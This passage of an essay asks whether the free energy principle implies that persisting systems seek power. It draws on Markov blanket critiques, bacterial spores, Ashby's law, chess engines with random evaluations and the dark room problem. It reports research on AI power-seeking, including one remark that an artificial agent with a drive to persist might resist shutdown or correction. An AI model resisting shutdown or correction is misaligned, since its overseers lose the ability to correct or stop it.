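This holds only if *b* always equals *a*/4. But *b* depends only on *m*, and *m* receives no information about *a*. At *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, descent on free energy predicts a drift of −2.12, but the true drift is −2. The discrepancy is small, but a single counterexample refutes a theorem about all such systems.

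Biehl and colleagues have a second example, in which the senses affect the inside and the inside affects the actions. This avoids the possible objection that it is unfair to use an inside that is cut off from everything. The equation for the active variable requires the average belief to fall as the internal variable rises, but the equation for the internal variable requires the average belief to rise, so no belief satisfies both.

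Even where the free energy description works, the belief can be badly wrong. In another example, the variables form a chain and the inside "believes" that the outside is near a fixed value. That value could be 10 when the outside is really near 0, a divergence of 50 nats. The system still descends its free energy, because neither its inside nor its actions affect the size of the error. So a system could fit the mathematics perfectly and have no usable knowledge of its surroundings, which would make it hard for the system to control them.

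### What the defenders conceded

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied with good humour in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, writing that "no one likes to be told that they have made mistakes". They say that some of the observations are correct but none undermines the principle.

They say that the principle applies only to systems that have both kinds of boundary and whose circulating flow (the part of the motion that leaves surprisal unchanged) doesn't link the inside or the actions to the senses or the outside. They admit that early papers didn't make these requirements explicit. The restriction on flow excludes the counterexample, because the one-way push from *a* to *y* creates such a link. But the counterexample is a very simple case of something acting on the world.

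Friston and colleagues reply that the size of the error in the badly wrong belief doesn't matter as long as it is the same everywhere, since only the slope affects the motion. They concede that nothing guarantees the error will be the same everywhere. They deny claiming that systems minimise variational free energy, and say only that a system settling into its steady state "can always be read as approximating approximate Bayesian inference". The beliefs are also assigned to the average internal state for each state of the boundary, so the inference appears only on average.

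Biehl and colleagues regard this as a different theory, to which their counterexamples don't apply. But they point out that this average depends entirely on the boundary, so it can't contain more information about the outside than the boundary does. It is then unclear why we should attribute the beliefs to the inside.

### How narrow the valid range is

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues asked how many systems meet the stricter requirements. They studied linear systems in which each variable returns to its resting value, weakly influences some of the others, and receives steady noise. They reasoned that if the derivation failed for these systems, it was unlikely to work for more complex ones. They took the pattern of influence and the steady state for granted and tested the remaining assumptions.

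If the nudges are weak, the statistical boundary holds to a first approximation, and the remaining error depends on products of nudges. When every nudge is a tenth as strong as a variable's own return, the leftover correlation between inside and outside is only about 0.005. It arises because both sides still carry effects of the boundary's earlier states, which its present state doesn't record. A blanket may therefore be a reasonable approximation for weakly coupled things.

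The restriction on circulating flow did much worse. A one-way influence creates a circulation in proportion to its strength, and the circulation cancels only if an equal influence runs the other way. But the definition of the boundary forbids some of these return influences, because the outside may not act directly on the active variables, nor the inside on the sensory ones. Removing the circulation therefore requires cutting the direct links from the active variables to the outside and from the sensory variables to the inside. This leaves a chain that runs from the outside through the sensory variables, then the active variables, to the inside, in which neighbours influence each other equally strongly. Biehl and colleagues had already derived this chain from similar assumptions, and doubted that "sensory" and "active" still meant much in it.

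Only a very narrow range of systems has such exact balances. Aguilera and colleagues argue that living things typically don't, since they regulate the flow of matter and energy to keep their insides different from their outsides. The restriction is especially damaging to a claim about power, because a system that controls another influences it much more than it is influenced in return, as a helmsman does a ship. A theorem that applies only when two sides influence each other equally can't show that either will gain control of the other.

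Aguilera and colleagues raise a second problem, which affects even the systems that qualify. The free energy describes the average motion of all the cases that share a boundary state, but what any one system does next depends on its history. They compare this to the claim that a population maximises its fitness on average, which is little help in predicting how a particular organism will behave. In their simulations, a variable that followed the free energy drifted away from the true most likely state of the outside, even when they reduced the noise a hundredfold. In one two-variable system, the real motion spirals in towards the centre while the average flow points away from it. For weak couplings, the two descriptions agree only if there is both no noise and an agent that observes the world without affecting it, and therefore has no power.

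### Replies and repairs

The critique drew several published comments. In one, *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accept that earlier papers were ambiguous about how a system's most likely state moves, but argue that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret the slopes and minima of surprisal and free energy. They also credit the critique with improving the field's understanding of its mathematics.

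Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agree that missing links don't guarantee a statistical boundary, and derive the conditions under which they do. If every part of a large system interacts only with its neighbours, most of the terms that could prevent a boundary are zero, and the probability that the rest are also zero approaches one as the number of variables grows. A cell, with its many short-range interactions, might therefore have a boundary even though a four-variable toy model doesn't. They leave it to future work to check whether realistic models are local in this sense.

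Heins then joined some of the critics for such a check in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022). They examined a pair of coupled Lorenz systems (a standard model of chaos) and a version of the Ising model, a network of two-state units. Sparse connections didn't guarantee a blanket in either. In the Ising model, states further from equilibrium tended to be further from having a blanket, which is discouraging because living things are far from equilibrium.

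The path-based version of the theory answers the first objection better. The leftover correlation comes from the boundary's past, so one can condition on the boundary's whole trajectory instead of its present state. If the noise sources are independent, and the starting states are too, the pattern of influence makes the inside and outside independent given that trajectory. This restores a sound definition of a boundary, but it doesn't show that the inside holds accurate beliefs, let alone that it uses them to gain control.

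### Whose boundary it is

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and three colleagues raise a different objection, which would hold even if the mathematics were flawless. They distinguish "Pearl blankets" from "Friston blankets". A Pearl blanket, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a modelling tool for identifying which variables in a model one can ignore when working out the value of another. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the mathematics supplies only Pearl blankets, and that moving from these to Friston blankets takes philosophical assumptions that need their own defence.

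A Pearl blanket depends on which variables the modeller includes. Someone who also models the wall that holds up the beam may need a different blanket for the same clock. *Enactive-Dynamic Social Cognition and Active Inference* takes the modest view, listing synchronised pendulums as part of the natural world and active inference as a scientific construct.

Whether an animal seems to acquire resources can depend on where we draw its boundary. The water boatman is an insect that breathes under water from air bubbles trapped in the hairs on its abdomen. Kirchhoff and colleagues count the bubbles as part of its blanket, since it couldn't survive without them. On that view, an insect collecting air is maintaining its own boundary, but if we draw the boundary at its skin, it seems to be taking something from the environment. Defenders can reply, as Ramstead and colleagues did about maps and territories,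 that a model may pick out a real feature of its subject. That seems right for a cell membrane, but someone has to show it case by case.

### What is left of the five steps

Bruineberg's objection affects the first step of the argument from persistence to power, which is that anything that persists stays in only a few of its possible states. This can still be true of a cell or a clock, but we can no longer use the mathematics to determine which collections of variables count as things.

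The counterexamples of Biehl and colleagues leave part of the second step intact. A system in a steady state still tends, on average, to drift toward lower surprisal, as the bead does. But it no longer follows that its internal states encode beliefs about the outside, and the third step needs such beliefs for the system to plan. Aguilera and colleagues weaken the third step further, since an average over many possible histories doesn't show what a particular system is trying to bring about.

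The last two steps, from needing control to having it and then to seeking it, don't depend on Markov blankets, so these criticisms neither support nor refute those steps. Biehl and colleagues also exempt models that *assume* an agent that minimises free energy, because they don't derive the agent from the mere existence of a boundary. One can still ask whether such an agent would seek power, but the answer would apply to other persisting things only if they worked the same way.

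## A bacterium and its spore, two ways of staying alive

The fourth step of the argument, that lasting requires control, is most plausible for living things. A laser holds the bead in its trap, but a bacterium has to find food and repair its own parts. The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* is a good test of this step because it can survive in two ways. While there is food, it swims, feeds and divides. When food runs out, it can produce a spore, which does almost nothing and can outlast the swimming cell by decades.

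### How a bacterium finds food

Bacterial swimming is best understood in *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It swims by rotating several filaments called flagella. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle and the cell swims fairly straight for about a second. When one or more turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second before setting off in a largely random direction.

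The cell can't steer towards food, but it tumbles less often while conditions are improving. Its receptors bind attractants such as the amino acid aspartate. Empty receptors keep an enzyme called CheA active, which attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY. CheY with phosphate makes the flagella more likely to turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles. When aspartate binds, CheA becomes less active and the run lasts longer. Other enzymes then gradually add chemical tags to the receptors, which bring CheA back to its usual activity. The tags serve as a record of recent concentrations, so the cell responds to whether there is more aspartate now than a few seconds ago. *B. subtilis* uses similar proteins, but its attractants raise CheA's activity, and CheY with phosphate lengthens its runs.

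A small difference in run length is enough to bring the cell closer to food. Suppose it swims along a line at 20 micrometres a second, for 1.5 seconds at a time when the concentration is rising and 1 second when it is falling. Each pair of runs takes it 30 micrometres forward and 20 back. If we ignore the tumbles, it approaches the food at 4 micrometres, or about two body lengths, a second.

Woodlice reach the dark in much the same way. Two experiments show that the bacterium, like woodlice, seeks only in the weaker sense. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland abruptly raised the concentration of an attractant everywhere around some *Salmonella*, close relatives of *E. coli*. No direction was better than any other, but the cells still stopped tumbling for a while and swam straight ahead. Julius Adler had shown in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some substances it can barely use as food.

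*The Problem of Meaning* cites a simulated bacterium that learned to find food by choosing the actions with the least expected free energy. It argues that such models are close enough to real bacteria to be informative, but leaves open exactly how the two are related. The simulation shows that planning *can* produce this behaviour, but the proteins in *E. coli* produce it without comparing any plans.

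### How many responses survival takes

The best general reason to think that survival requires a lot of control comes from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals). His law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), sets a minimum on the number of different responses a regulator needs.

Suppose the surroundings push a cell's temperature above its ideal by a whole number of degrees from 0 to 7, each equally likely. The cell can either do nothing or cool itself by 4 degrees. If it cools itself whenever the excess is 4 or more, it ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees too warm, so the eight possible disturbances lead to only four outcomes.

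No other pair of cooling responses can do better. Under any one response, the eight disturbances lead to eight different temperatures. With two responses, at most two disturbances can therefore end at the same temperature, so there are at least 8/2 = 4 possible final temperatures. To reach the same temperature every time, the cell needs eight responses, ranging from no cooling to 7 degrees of cooling.

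In terms of entropy (H), the law is

H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) − H(responses)

Eight equally likely disturbances have 3 bits of entropy, and two responses have at most 1 bit, so at least 2 bits remain in the outcomes.

The law connects persistence to empowerment. If the cell has eight cooling settings that reliably produce eight distinguishable temperatures whatever the disturbance, it has 3 bits of empowerment. With two such settings, it has only 1. A system of this kind that has to hold a single state needs another bit of empowerment each time the number of possible disturbances doubles. An organism whose world kept getting more varied would therefore need more and more power in this sense, whatever its other traits.

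But the number of responses the cell needs depends on how exact the outcome has to be. If the cell can tolerate an excess of 3 degrees, two responses are enough. The law also applies only to disturbances that reach the system, and it gives no reason for a cell that already has eight suitable responses to add a ninth.

### The argument from mortality

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim about empowerment in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They are interested in artificial agents that could look after themselves and others in places such as care homes and disaster zones. An embodied agent is part of its environment, so the environment can damage its senses, its limbs and whatever chooses its actions. Unless it acts, it drifts towards a terminal state, which it cannot leave.

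Empowerment is zero in a terminal state because every action there has the same result. Christov-Moore and colleagues infer that higher empowerment is associated, on average, with a better chance of avoiding such states. To last as long as possible in an open-ended world, an agent should therefore have as much control as it can over whatever affects its survival. They add that this favours agents that avoid death and, more generally, the loss of options.

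The inference is weaker than it looks because, although death leaves an agent with no options, an agent can have no options without being dead or dying. A patient under general anaesthetic has no empowerment during the operation and may survive because they cannot act. Extra options can also be bad. A junction with eight exits, seven of which lead into different pits, gives an agent 3 bits of empowerment over one step, whereas a corridor with two safe exits gives it 1 bit.

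Christov-Moore and colleagues can reply that the time horizon matters, as they stress. Over many steps, the pits lead nowhere, while the corridor may lead to many places. This makes long-term empowerment a better guide to survival, at least where new dangers keep appearing and new options help against them.

Their argument also fits awkwardly with the free energy principle. Friston's 2013 proof assumed that the share of time a system spends in each state settles to a fixed value. An animal with a 1% chance of dying each day has about a 2.6% chance of being alive after a year (0.99^365). The only probability distribution that never changes is one in which the animal is certainly dead, so death has a surprisal of zero. The first step of the argument avoids this by covering only a stretch of the animal's life, but that assumes the animal survives. Christov-Moore and colleagues instead assume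 a drive to persist and a world with states from which there is no return.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also don't expect such agents simply to dominate others. They argue that agents who cooperate can often reach more futures than agents who work alone or fight, so helping others stay capable can increase an agent's own empowerment. In one study they cite, simulated agents that had to keep themselves alive and could observe a partner's condition showed no care for the partner until its condition became part of their own drive. This suggests that shared danger alone isn't enough to make agents help each other. Christov-Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that an artificial agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction.

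### The spore

Ashby recognised that an organism can also survive disturbances by blocking them. His examples include a tortoise's shell and a tree's bark. The bacterial endospore is a more extreme case.

When *B. subtilis* starves, it can divide into two unequal compartments. The larger, the mother cell, engulfs the smaller, which becomes the spore, and builds layers around it, including a thick inner wall and a coat of dozens of proteins. After about eight hours the mother cell bursts and releases the spore. Water makes up about 80% of the weight of a growing cell, but only 25–50% of the weight of the spore's core. A compound of calcium and dipicolinic acid has replaced much of the water there. Enzymes barely work in such dry conditions, and researchers can detect little or no metabolism. Small proteins bind to the DNA and protect it. Many spores survive boiling, which is why hospitals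 sterilise instruments with pressurised steam at 121 °C or more.

Good evidence shows that spores can last for decades. In 1964 J. B. Wilson and K. E. Russell reported growing anthrax bacteria from soil that had been stored for 60 years. In 1995 Raúl Cano and Monica Borucki reported reviving spores from a bee in amber at least 25 million years old, and another group later claimed to have revived a bacterium from a salt crystal ten times older. Many microbiologists suspect that modern bacteria contaminated these two samples. In 2014 researchers sealed *B. subtilis* spores in glass vials for an experiment meant to run for 500 years.

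The spore can still sense nutrients, such as the amino acid L-alanine, which bind to receptors in its inner membrane. When enough nutrient molecules bind, the spore germinates: the core releases its dipicolinic acid, takes up water and, within minutes, begins to revive. Kaito Kikuchi, Gürol Süel and colleagues found in 2022 that spores can also add up brief exposures to nutrients, each too weak to trigger germination on its own. Each exposure lets some potassium flow out of the core, which brings the spore closer to germinating. The spore can do this without any metabolism because the mother cell's work left the potassium in place.

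Ashby's law explains why the spore can survive with so few responses. If its coat and dry core make all eight disturbances in the temperature example harmless, the variety that matters falls from 3 bits to zero, and the spore doesn't need to choose between responses. It can stay closed or germinate, and the nutrients around it largely determine which it does. Its empowerment while dormant is therefore close to zero, even though it is far from a terminal state. If we also count the options of the cell that may eventually emerge, the spore has long-term empowerment, but then an agent could have plenty of long-term empowerment while acquiring nothing for sixty years.

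The spore depends on control at other times. An active cell had to build it, and the spore's DNA slowly gathers damage that only a reviving cell can repair. A lineage of bacteria whose spores never germinated would die out. But fairly brief periods of activity can be enough to keep the lineage going, and the spore persists through the long gaps between them.

### How much control the active cell needs

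Even an active cell may do better with less control. *E. coli* growing on plentiful glucose makes few flagella. They take a lot of energy to build and run, and a cell surrounded by food has little use for them.

Over a longer period, a whole lineage can lose its means of control. *Buchnera*, a relative of *E. coli*, has lived inside the cells of aphids for more than 150 million years. The insects provide a steady environment, and *Buchnera* now has about 600 genes, compared with more than 4,000 in *E. coli*. It can't swim, and it has lost most of the genes for adjusting its activity to changing conditions. It has still survived, although it can no longer live without aphids.

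The need for control is more likely to keep growing when the disturbances come from something that adapts, though even then control need not increase endlessly. In 2002 Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey reported growing the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* with a virus that infects it, for about 400 bacterial generations. The bacteria evolved resistance to a widening range of viruses, and the viruses evolved to infect a widening range of bacteria. But when Alex Hall and colleagues studied the same species in a longer experiment in 2011, they found that this escalation slowed. Particular defences then came and went instead of accumulating, probably because broad resistance makes the bacteria less fit in other ways.

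### Stability and self-production

Enactivists think that minds grow out of the activity by which living things maintain themselves. They object that the free energy principle describes the wrong kind of persistence. Their view develops the theory of autopoiesis, which holds that a living system continually produces its own parts and so sets itself apart from its surroundings. Some philosophers have tried to merge enactivism with the free energy principle. Bogotá reports in *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?* that Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer think these attempts misunderstand the enactive concepts.

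Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer point out that a crystal growing in a solution organises itself, holds together and lasts, but doesn't regenerate the processes that formed it. A theory that treats lasting structure as the mark of life therefore misses what distinguishes a cell from a crystal. Like Colombo and Wright, they object that a steady state fixes the possible states in advance, whereas organisms keep changing theirs, for example by learning a skill. Treating a whole life as a single steady state with many phases would make all of a person's activities statistically routine, so nobody could take up something new, such as driving.

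*Every body's gotta eat* (Nave, 2022) illustrates the point about self-production with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid. The centre keeps the grid's power lines at 400 kilovolts, for example by changing prices or releasing stored water. It runs on electricity itself, so it depends on its own success. But if the current stopped, its transistors and wires would stay intact, and it could resume work when the current returned. A cell's membrane and enzymes, by contrast, are unstable, and without the metabolism that rebuilds them the cell falls apart for good.

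The spore doesn't fit this contrast neatly, because it too stays intact without a supply of energy and can start again later. Nave could answer that the spore also decays, only much more slowly, and that it had to come from a metabolising cell. That seems right, but it makes precariousness a matter of degree, with timescales from minutes to decades or more.

Nave has since expanded the criticism into a book, *A Drive to Survive*. According to Penguin Random House's description, the book criticizes the claim that a living system must consistently show the same "most likely" pattern of activity to survive.

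Defenders have a good answer to the complaint about steady states. The path-based version of the theory doesn't require them, and Pagnoni (2023) points out in *An exciting path ahead* that it can therefore accommodate organisms that change dramatically yet keep their identity. Bogotá agrees, and argues that the principle can be a tool for modelling self-production even though it doesn't define life. *The Problem of Meaning* suggests that organisms may return to their usual states on average without ever settling into them, and that such systems could learn in ways that depend on their history. It concedes that the models still have to be built.

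These replies may defend the principle against the enactivists, but a description that fits the crystal, the spore and the swimming cell doesn't support the claim that all persisting systems seek power. The enactivists offer a better reason to expect organisms to acquire things. On Nave's account, a system that must keep rebuilding itself is "intrinsically active in seeking out a continual supply of energy". But this gives the system a reason to obtain only as much energy as the rebuilding takes.

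### Selection and the capture of energy

Natural selection can favour taking more than that. The free energy principle describes how a single system behaves while it lasts, whereas selection works on populations whose members differ, inherit their differences and leave unequal numbers of descendants. It favours traits that spread, whether or not they help anything last. In a rich broth, a cell that divides every half hour has 1,024 descendants after five hours, while an ungerminated spore is still one spore. Selection has also favoured the process of making that spore, which kills the mother cell.

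Selection has also equipped *B. subtilis* to take resources by force. In 2003 José González-Pastor and colleagues reported that starving cells that have begun forming spores kill neighbours that haven't, by releasing toxins. The killers feed on what the dead cells release, which lets them delay completing their own spores.

Alfred Lotka proposed a general version of this idea in 1922. He argued that selection favours organisms that are better at capturing energy, and so tends to increase the total flow of energy through living things, as long as some usable energy and matter remain unclaimed. The ecologist Howard Odum developed this into the maximum power principle. "Power" here means energy per unit of time, as in physics, not causal influence, empowerment or POWER.

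In 1955 Odum and his colleague Richard Pinkerton argued that successful systems sacrifice some efficiency for speed. A battery shows the trade-off, since it delivers the most useful power when half of its energy is wasted. If a 10-volt battery with an internal resistance of 1 ohm drives a 9-ohm device, the current is 1 amp and the device receives 9 of the 10 watts supplied. With a 1-ohm device, the current rises to 5 amps and the device receives 25 watts out of 50. With a device of a ninth of an ohm, the current is 9 amps, but the device receives only 9 watts out of 90.

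Microbes face a similar trade-off. Many can ferment sugar quickly, which yields about 2 units of chemical energy per molecule of glucose, or respire it more slowly, which yields about 30. In 2001 Thomas Pfeiffer, Stefan Schuster and Sebastian Bonhoeffer used a mathematical model to show that fast, wasteful cells can outcompete efficient ones when they share a food supply, even though the population would do better if every cell were efficient. In 2008 John DeLong reported that the maximum power principle predicted the outcomes of published experiments in which two species competed.

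The result changes when cells don't share their food. In a 2013 study, Herwig Bachmann and colleagues grew *Lactococcus lactis*, a bacterium used in making cheese, in tiny water droplets suspended in oil. Each droplet began with about one cell, so no rival could take that cell's sugar. Selection then favoured mutants that grew more slowly but produced more cells from the same amount of food. The pressure to capture energy quickly thus came from competition for a shared supply, which a persisting system may not face.

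Lotka's proviso also matters, because algae that capture more sunlight may be unable to turn it into growth if their lake is short of phosphorus. Odum applied the principle to whole ecosystems, where the argument from natural selection is weaker because a forest doesn't leave offspring that inherit its rate of energy use.

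## A dark room and a chess engine, and whether predictability is power

Natural selection gives some organisms a reason to take more than they need, but it isn't part of the free energy principle. An argument from online discussions of AI safety doesn't depend on selection or on any threat to survival. According to this argument, making the future more predictable is the same as gaining power over it. If so, anything that minimised free energy over its future would be seeking power by definition.

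### The argument from chess

The argument begins with a chess engine, a program that looks a set number of moves ahead, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. Normally the scores reflect things like how many pieces each side has left. If a programmer replaces them with random numbers, the engine still plays better the further ahead it looks, because it tends to reach positions where it has many legal moves. Chess players call this mobility, and it is a simple kind of power.

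Suppose Alice plays Bob in this way. She can predict her own moves because she chooses them, so the uncertainty comes from his. If there are n yes-or-no facts about Bob's play that she doesn't know, the game can branch in 2ⁿ ways, and each fact she learns halves that number. If she could read his mind, nothing would be uncertain, and according to the argument she would have all the power there is. Alice's share of influence over the game and everyone else's add up to one, so reducing the outside uncertainty increases her power by the same amount. In the argument, this outside uncertainty is free energy.

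### What the experiment found

Beal and Smith (1994), computer scientists in London, ran the original experiment and described it in *Random Evaluations in Chess*. An engine that looks ahead also finds checkmates, which makes it stronger however it scores other positions, so they had to control for this. The chess programmer Gerd Isenberg outlines their solution in a forum thread, *random evaluation perturbation factor*. The opponent looked equally far ahead and could find the same checkmates, but it scored every other position as zero and so chose its moves at random. When both players looked only one move ahead, random scores produced random play. As they looked further, the player with random scores rapidly became the stronger one.

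Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, later came across the effect by accident. In another thread, *Questions for the Stockfish team*, he explains that he had tried to make Crafty play very badly by replacing its scores with random numbers, but its rating did not fall below about 1800, the level of a decent club player. Another programmer, Daniel Shawul, objected that the scores weren't completely random, because they still included a hundredth of the normal evaluation.

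The effect arises because each player picks the best of several random numbers. Say Alice looks two moves ahead, at her own move and Bob's reply. She has two moves, one that leaves Bob 3 replies and one that leaves him 9. Each of the 12 resulting positions gets a random score, and Bob will choose the lowest one he can reach. Alice therefore avoids the move that could lead to the lowest score of all. That score has a 9/12 chance of being among the 9 replies, so 75% of the time she picks the move that leaves Bob only 3. If she looks one move further, the last choice is hers, so having more moves gives her a better chance of a high score.

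Levene and Fenner (1995) analysed the case of two moves. In a later paper, *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*, they proved a more general result for searches of any depth. Suppose that after one move Bob never has more choice than after another, Alice never has less, and there is a difference somewhere. Then the engine is more likely to pick the first move. (The proof assumes that, after a given move, all positions at the same depth offer the same number of moves.)

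The theorem doesn't apply when one move gives Alice more mobility but the other leaves Bob with less. In Levene and Fenner's example, Bob has two replies after move A, and Alice then has three moves whichever he chooses. After move B, Bob has one reply and Alice then has two moves. Move A leads to six final positions and move B to two, but if ties between scores are rare, the engine picks move A only 45% of the time. Levene and Fenner leave open how to measure mobility in such cases. The difficulty also arises outside chess. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that the claim may predict little because one can't always rank an agent's options by power.

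Beal expected the effect in nearly all games that people like to play. In *An Answer* (1994), he named Go as a possible exception, because the number of available moves shrinks steadily for both players, whoever is winning.

The experiment is good evidence that a tendency to keep options open can emerge without anyone programming it in, but much weaker evidence about predictability. The engine assumes Bob will choose the reply with the lowest score, so it doesn't estimate how uncertain his moves are. Leaving him fewer replies makes the game more predictable, but giving Alice more moves makes it less predictable for everyone except Alice.

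### Predictability and control

The claim that the two shares add up to one has a precise counterpart in information theory. Let H(O) be the uncertainty about what will happen before an agent has chosen an action. Some of it disappears once we know the action, and the rest remains:

H(O) = I(A;O) + H(O|A)

The middle term, I(A;O), is the information the action carries about the outcome, and its largest possible value is the agent's empowerment. The last term is the uncertainty from outside. Dividing the equation by H(O) gives two shares that add up to one, as in the argument. But a smaller last term means a larger middle term only if H(O) stays the same.

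If a prisoner's guards bring the same meals at the same times every day and ignore everything he does, he can predict his whole day perfectly. All three terms are then zero, even though he has no control over what happens.

A gambler can have control without predictability. Suppose she can enter one of four lotteries, each with eight equally likely prizes that the others don't offer. If she is equally likely to enter any of them, the total uncertainty over the 32 prizes is 5 bits. Her choice settles 2 bits and chance settles the other 3. In the prisoner's cell, her 2 bits of control and the 3 bits of uncertainty from chance would both fall to zero.

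The argument works if the casino replaces the lotteries with 32 buttons, one for each prize. The total is still 5 bits, but the gambler's choice now determines all of it. Reducing uncertainty increases power when it makes an agent's actions more reliable without reducing the variety of outcomes the agent can bring about. Making the world duller also reduces uncertainty, but it decreases power by reducing that variety.

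Reading Bob's mind wouldn't make prediction equivalent to power either. Alice might learn that he is about to checkmate her and that none of her moves can prevent it. Knowing his plan helps her only if she still has a move that could change the outcome.

A comparison with a cold room adds to the confusion. The argument's author points out that gas molecules have fewer available states in a cold room, and infers that a colder room has lower free energy. But the free energy of a gas is thermodynamic free energy, which is a different quantity from the free energy in the principle. Cooling a gas at constant volume raises its thermodynamic free energy, because thatquantity changes with temperature at a rate of minus the entropy.

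Power-seeking can be optimal in a Markov decision process, contrary to the argument's further claim that it doesn't arise there because nothing is uncertain. In this model of choice, the agent knows the current state, but its actions can still have random results. Turner and colleagues proved their theorems about power in this setting. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* shows that, in decision processes with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* summarises the result as applying to "fully observable environments", where most reward functions favour staying alive and keeping options open.

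The theorems count how many different goals lead through the same powerful states. In the chess example, the engine knows which move it prefers once it has drawn its 12 random scores. The 75% figure describes many such draws, and it would be the same if the engine were never uncertain about anything. The uncertainty belongs to an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal. Attributing it to the agent is an understandable mistake, because a player who can see a forced checkmate in eight moves has no use for mobility, and an agent that knows exactly what it wants and how to get it needs no spare options.

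### The dark room

A dark, silent, empty room is highly predictable, but being in one gives an agent little power, so predictability is not the same as power. Critics of the free energy principle have long used the dark room to make a different objection. An agent that minimises surprisal should apparently go into the nearest dark room and stay there, since nothing in it will ever be unexpected, but most animals don't do this. According to a passage quoted in *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy*, friends and colleagues invariably raise this objection when they first meet the idea.

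*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) is written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Christopher Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark). Friston answers that sensations are surprising only relative to a model, and that an animal's model includes its body and its evolved expectations. The room minimises how much the animal's sensations *vary*, whereas the principle is about how improbable they are under the model.

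For example, suppose an animal's model gives light a probability of 0.9 at any moment and darkness 0.1. In the dark room its sensations never vary, so their entropy is zero, but each moment of darkness has a surprisal of −ln 0.1 = 2.30 nats. Outside, where it is light nine-tenths of the time, the entropy rises to 0.33 nats but the average surprisal falls to the same value, so the animal should leave. Friston notes that animals that expect darkness also exist, and live in caves. A cave beetle whose model gives darkness a probability of 0.99 has a surprisal of only 0.01 nats in the room, and would average 4.15 nats outside.

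This answers the objection, but it allows almost any behaviour. Thornton illustrates this with four imaginary robots whose job is to film a football match. All of them minimise surprise, but they assign probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot finds blobs normal and does nothing. Another expects texture everywhere, so it wanders off and settles in front of a tartan flag in a back room. A third understands football, recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees. The fourth crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. Clark replied that selection would soon remove robots with unsuitable models. That seems right, but then selection would explain which behaviours we see, rather than the minimising of surprise.

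### The objection returns

Eight years later, in *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone revived the objection against predictive processing, a closely related theory on which the mind's core aim is to minimise its prediction errors. They first consider the reply that anyone in the room would get hungry and leave. But hunger is easy to predict, and they quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who observes that someone lying in the dark could correctly foresee getting hungrier and hungrier and then dying.

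Friston's answer requires people to predict things about themselves, such as that they won't stay in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone compare this to an argument by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained behaviour by reinforcement. When asked why people talk to themselves when nobody is there to reward them, Skinner said that they reinforce themselves. Noam Chomsky replied that this was either false or so elastic that it could explain anything. Sun and Firestone think that self-prediction is open to the same objection. If people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, nothing they did could count against the theory.

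Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* that brains make optimistic predictions, for example that blood sugar will stay adequate even during a famine, and then act to make them come true. The brain's confidence in a prediction, called its precision, determines whether the brain gives up the prediction or changes the world to fit it. On their account, a hunger striker has temporarily given a political expectation more precision than the expectation of adequate blood sugar. Seth, Millidge and colleagues instead reply in *Curious Inferences* that agents which minimise free energy over the long term will leave the dark room to gather information.

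Sun and Firestone answered both in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*. They imagined the dark room with a drip that supplies the right balance of salts and a thermostat that keeps the temperature ideal. Every bodily prediction would come true there, yet few people would stay. Defenders can add predictions about friends and hikes, but Sun and Firestone object that what counts as optimistic depends on what someone wants, so this brings desires back into a theory that was supposed to replace them. They also point out that people often make predictions and try to prove them wrong. Someone who expects to drink too much may leave their cash at home, although the theory seems to imply that they should drink to make the prediction come true. Seth and colleagues don't specify whether the long term means a day or a lifetime.

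In *Predictive Processing* (2020), Klein comments that the theory has a very small toolkit, with "no desires, no drives, no reward signals". He adds that describing a behaviour precisely doesn't mean one has found the mechanism behind it. The same applies to power-seeking. One can describe an ambitious politician as expecting to hold office and acting to avoid the surprise of losing, but that description would fit whatever the cause of the ambition.

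Fisher and Hohwy (2024), in *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, are sympathetic to the principle but dislike the appeal to optimistic predictions, because an agent can just as well "wish" for gloom and bring it about. They argue that disorder tends to increase, so agents come to expect any settled situation to deteriorate. An agent in a dark room therefore finds the room increasingly uncertain and leaves in the hope of being safe elsewhere for a while. They suggest that every agent that exists believes, at the deepest level, that the world offers it such opportunities. They even say that an agent has enough of an advantage over its surroundings to shape them for as long as it exists.

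This comes closer than the other replies to a universal motive for control. Fisher and Hohwy present it as a hypothesis that evidence could overturn, and it seems doubtful for a bacterial spore, which lasts for decades by staying put. Even if it is true of animals, an upper hand just large enough to keep an agent going needn't grow, and moving to a safer place is different from taking control of it.

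### What decides whether an agent seeks control

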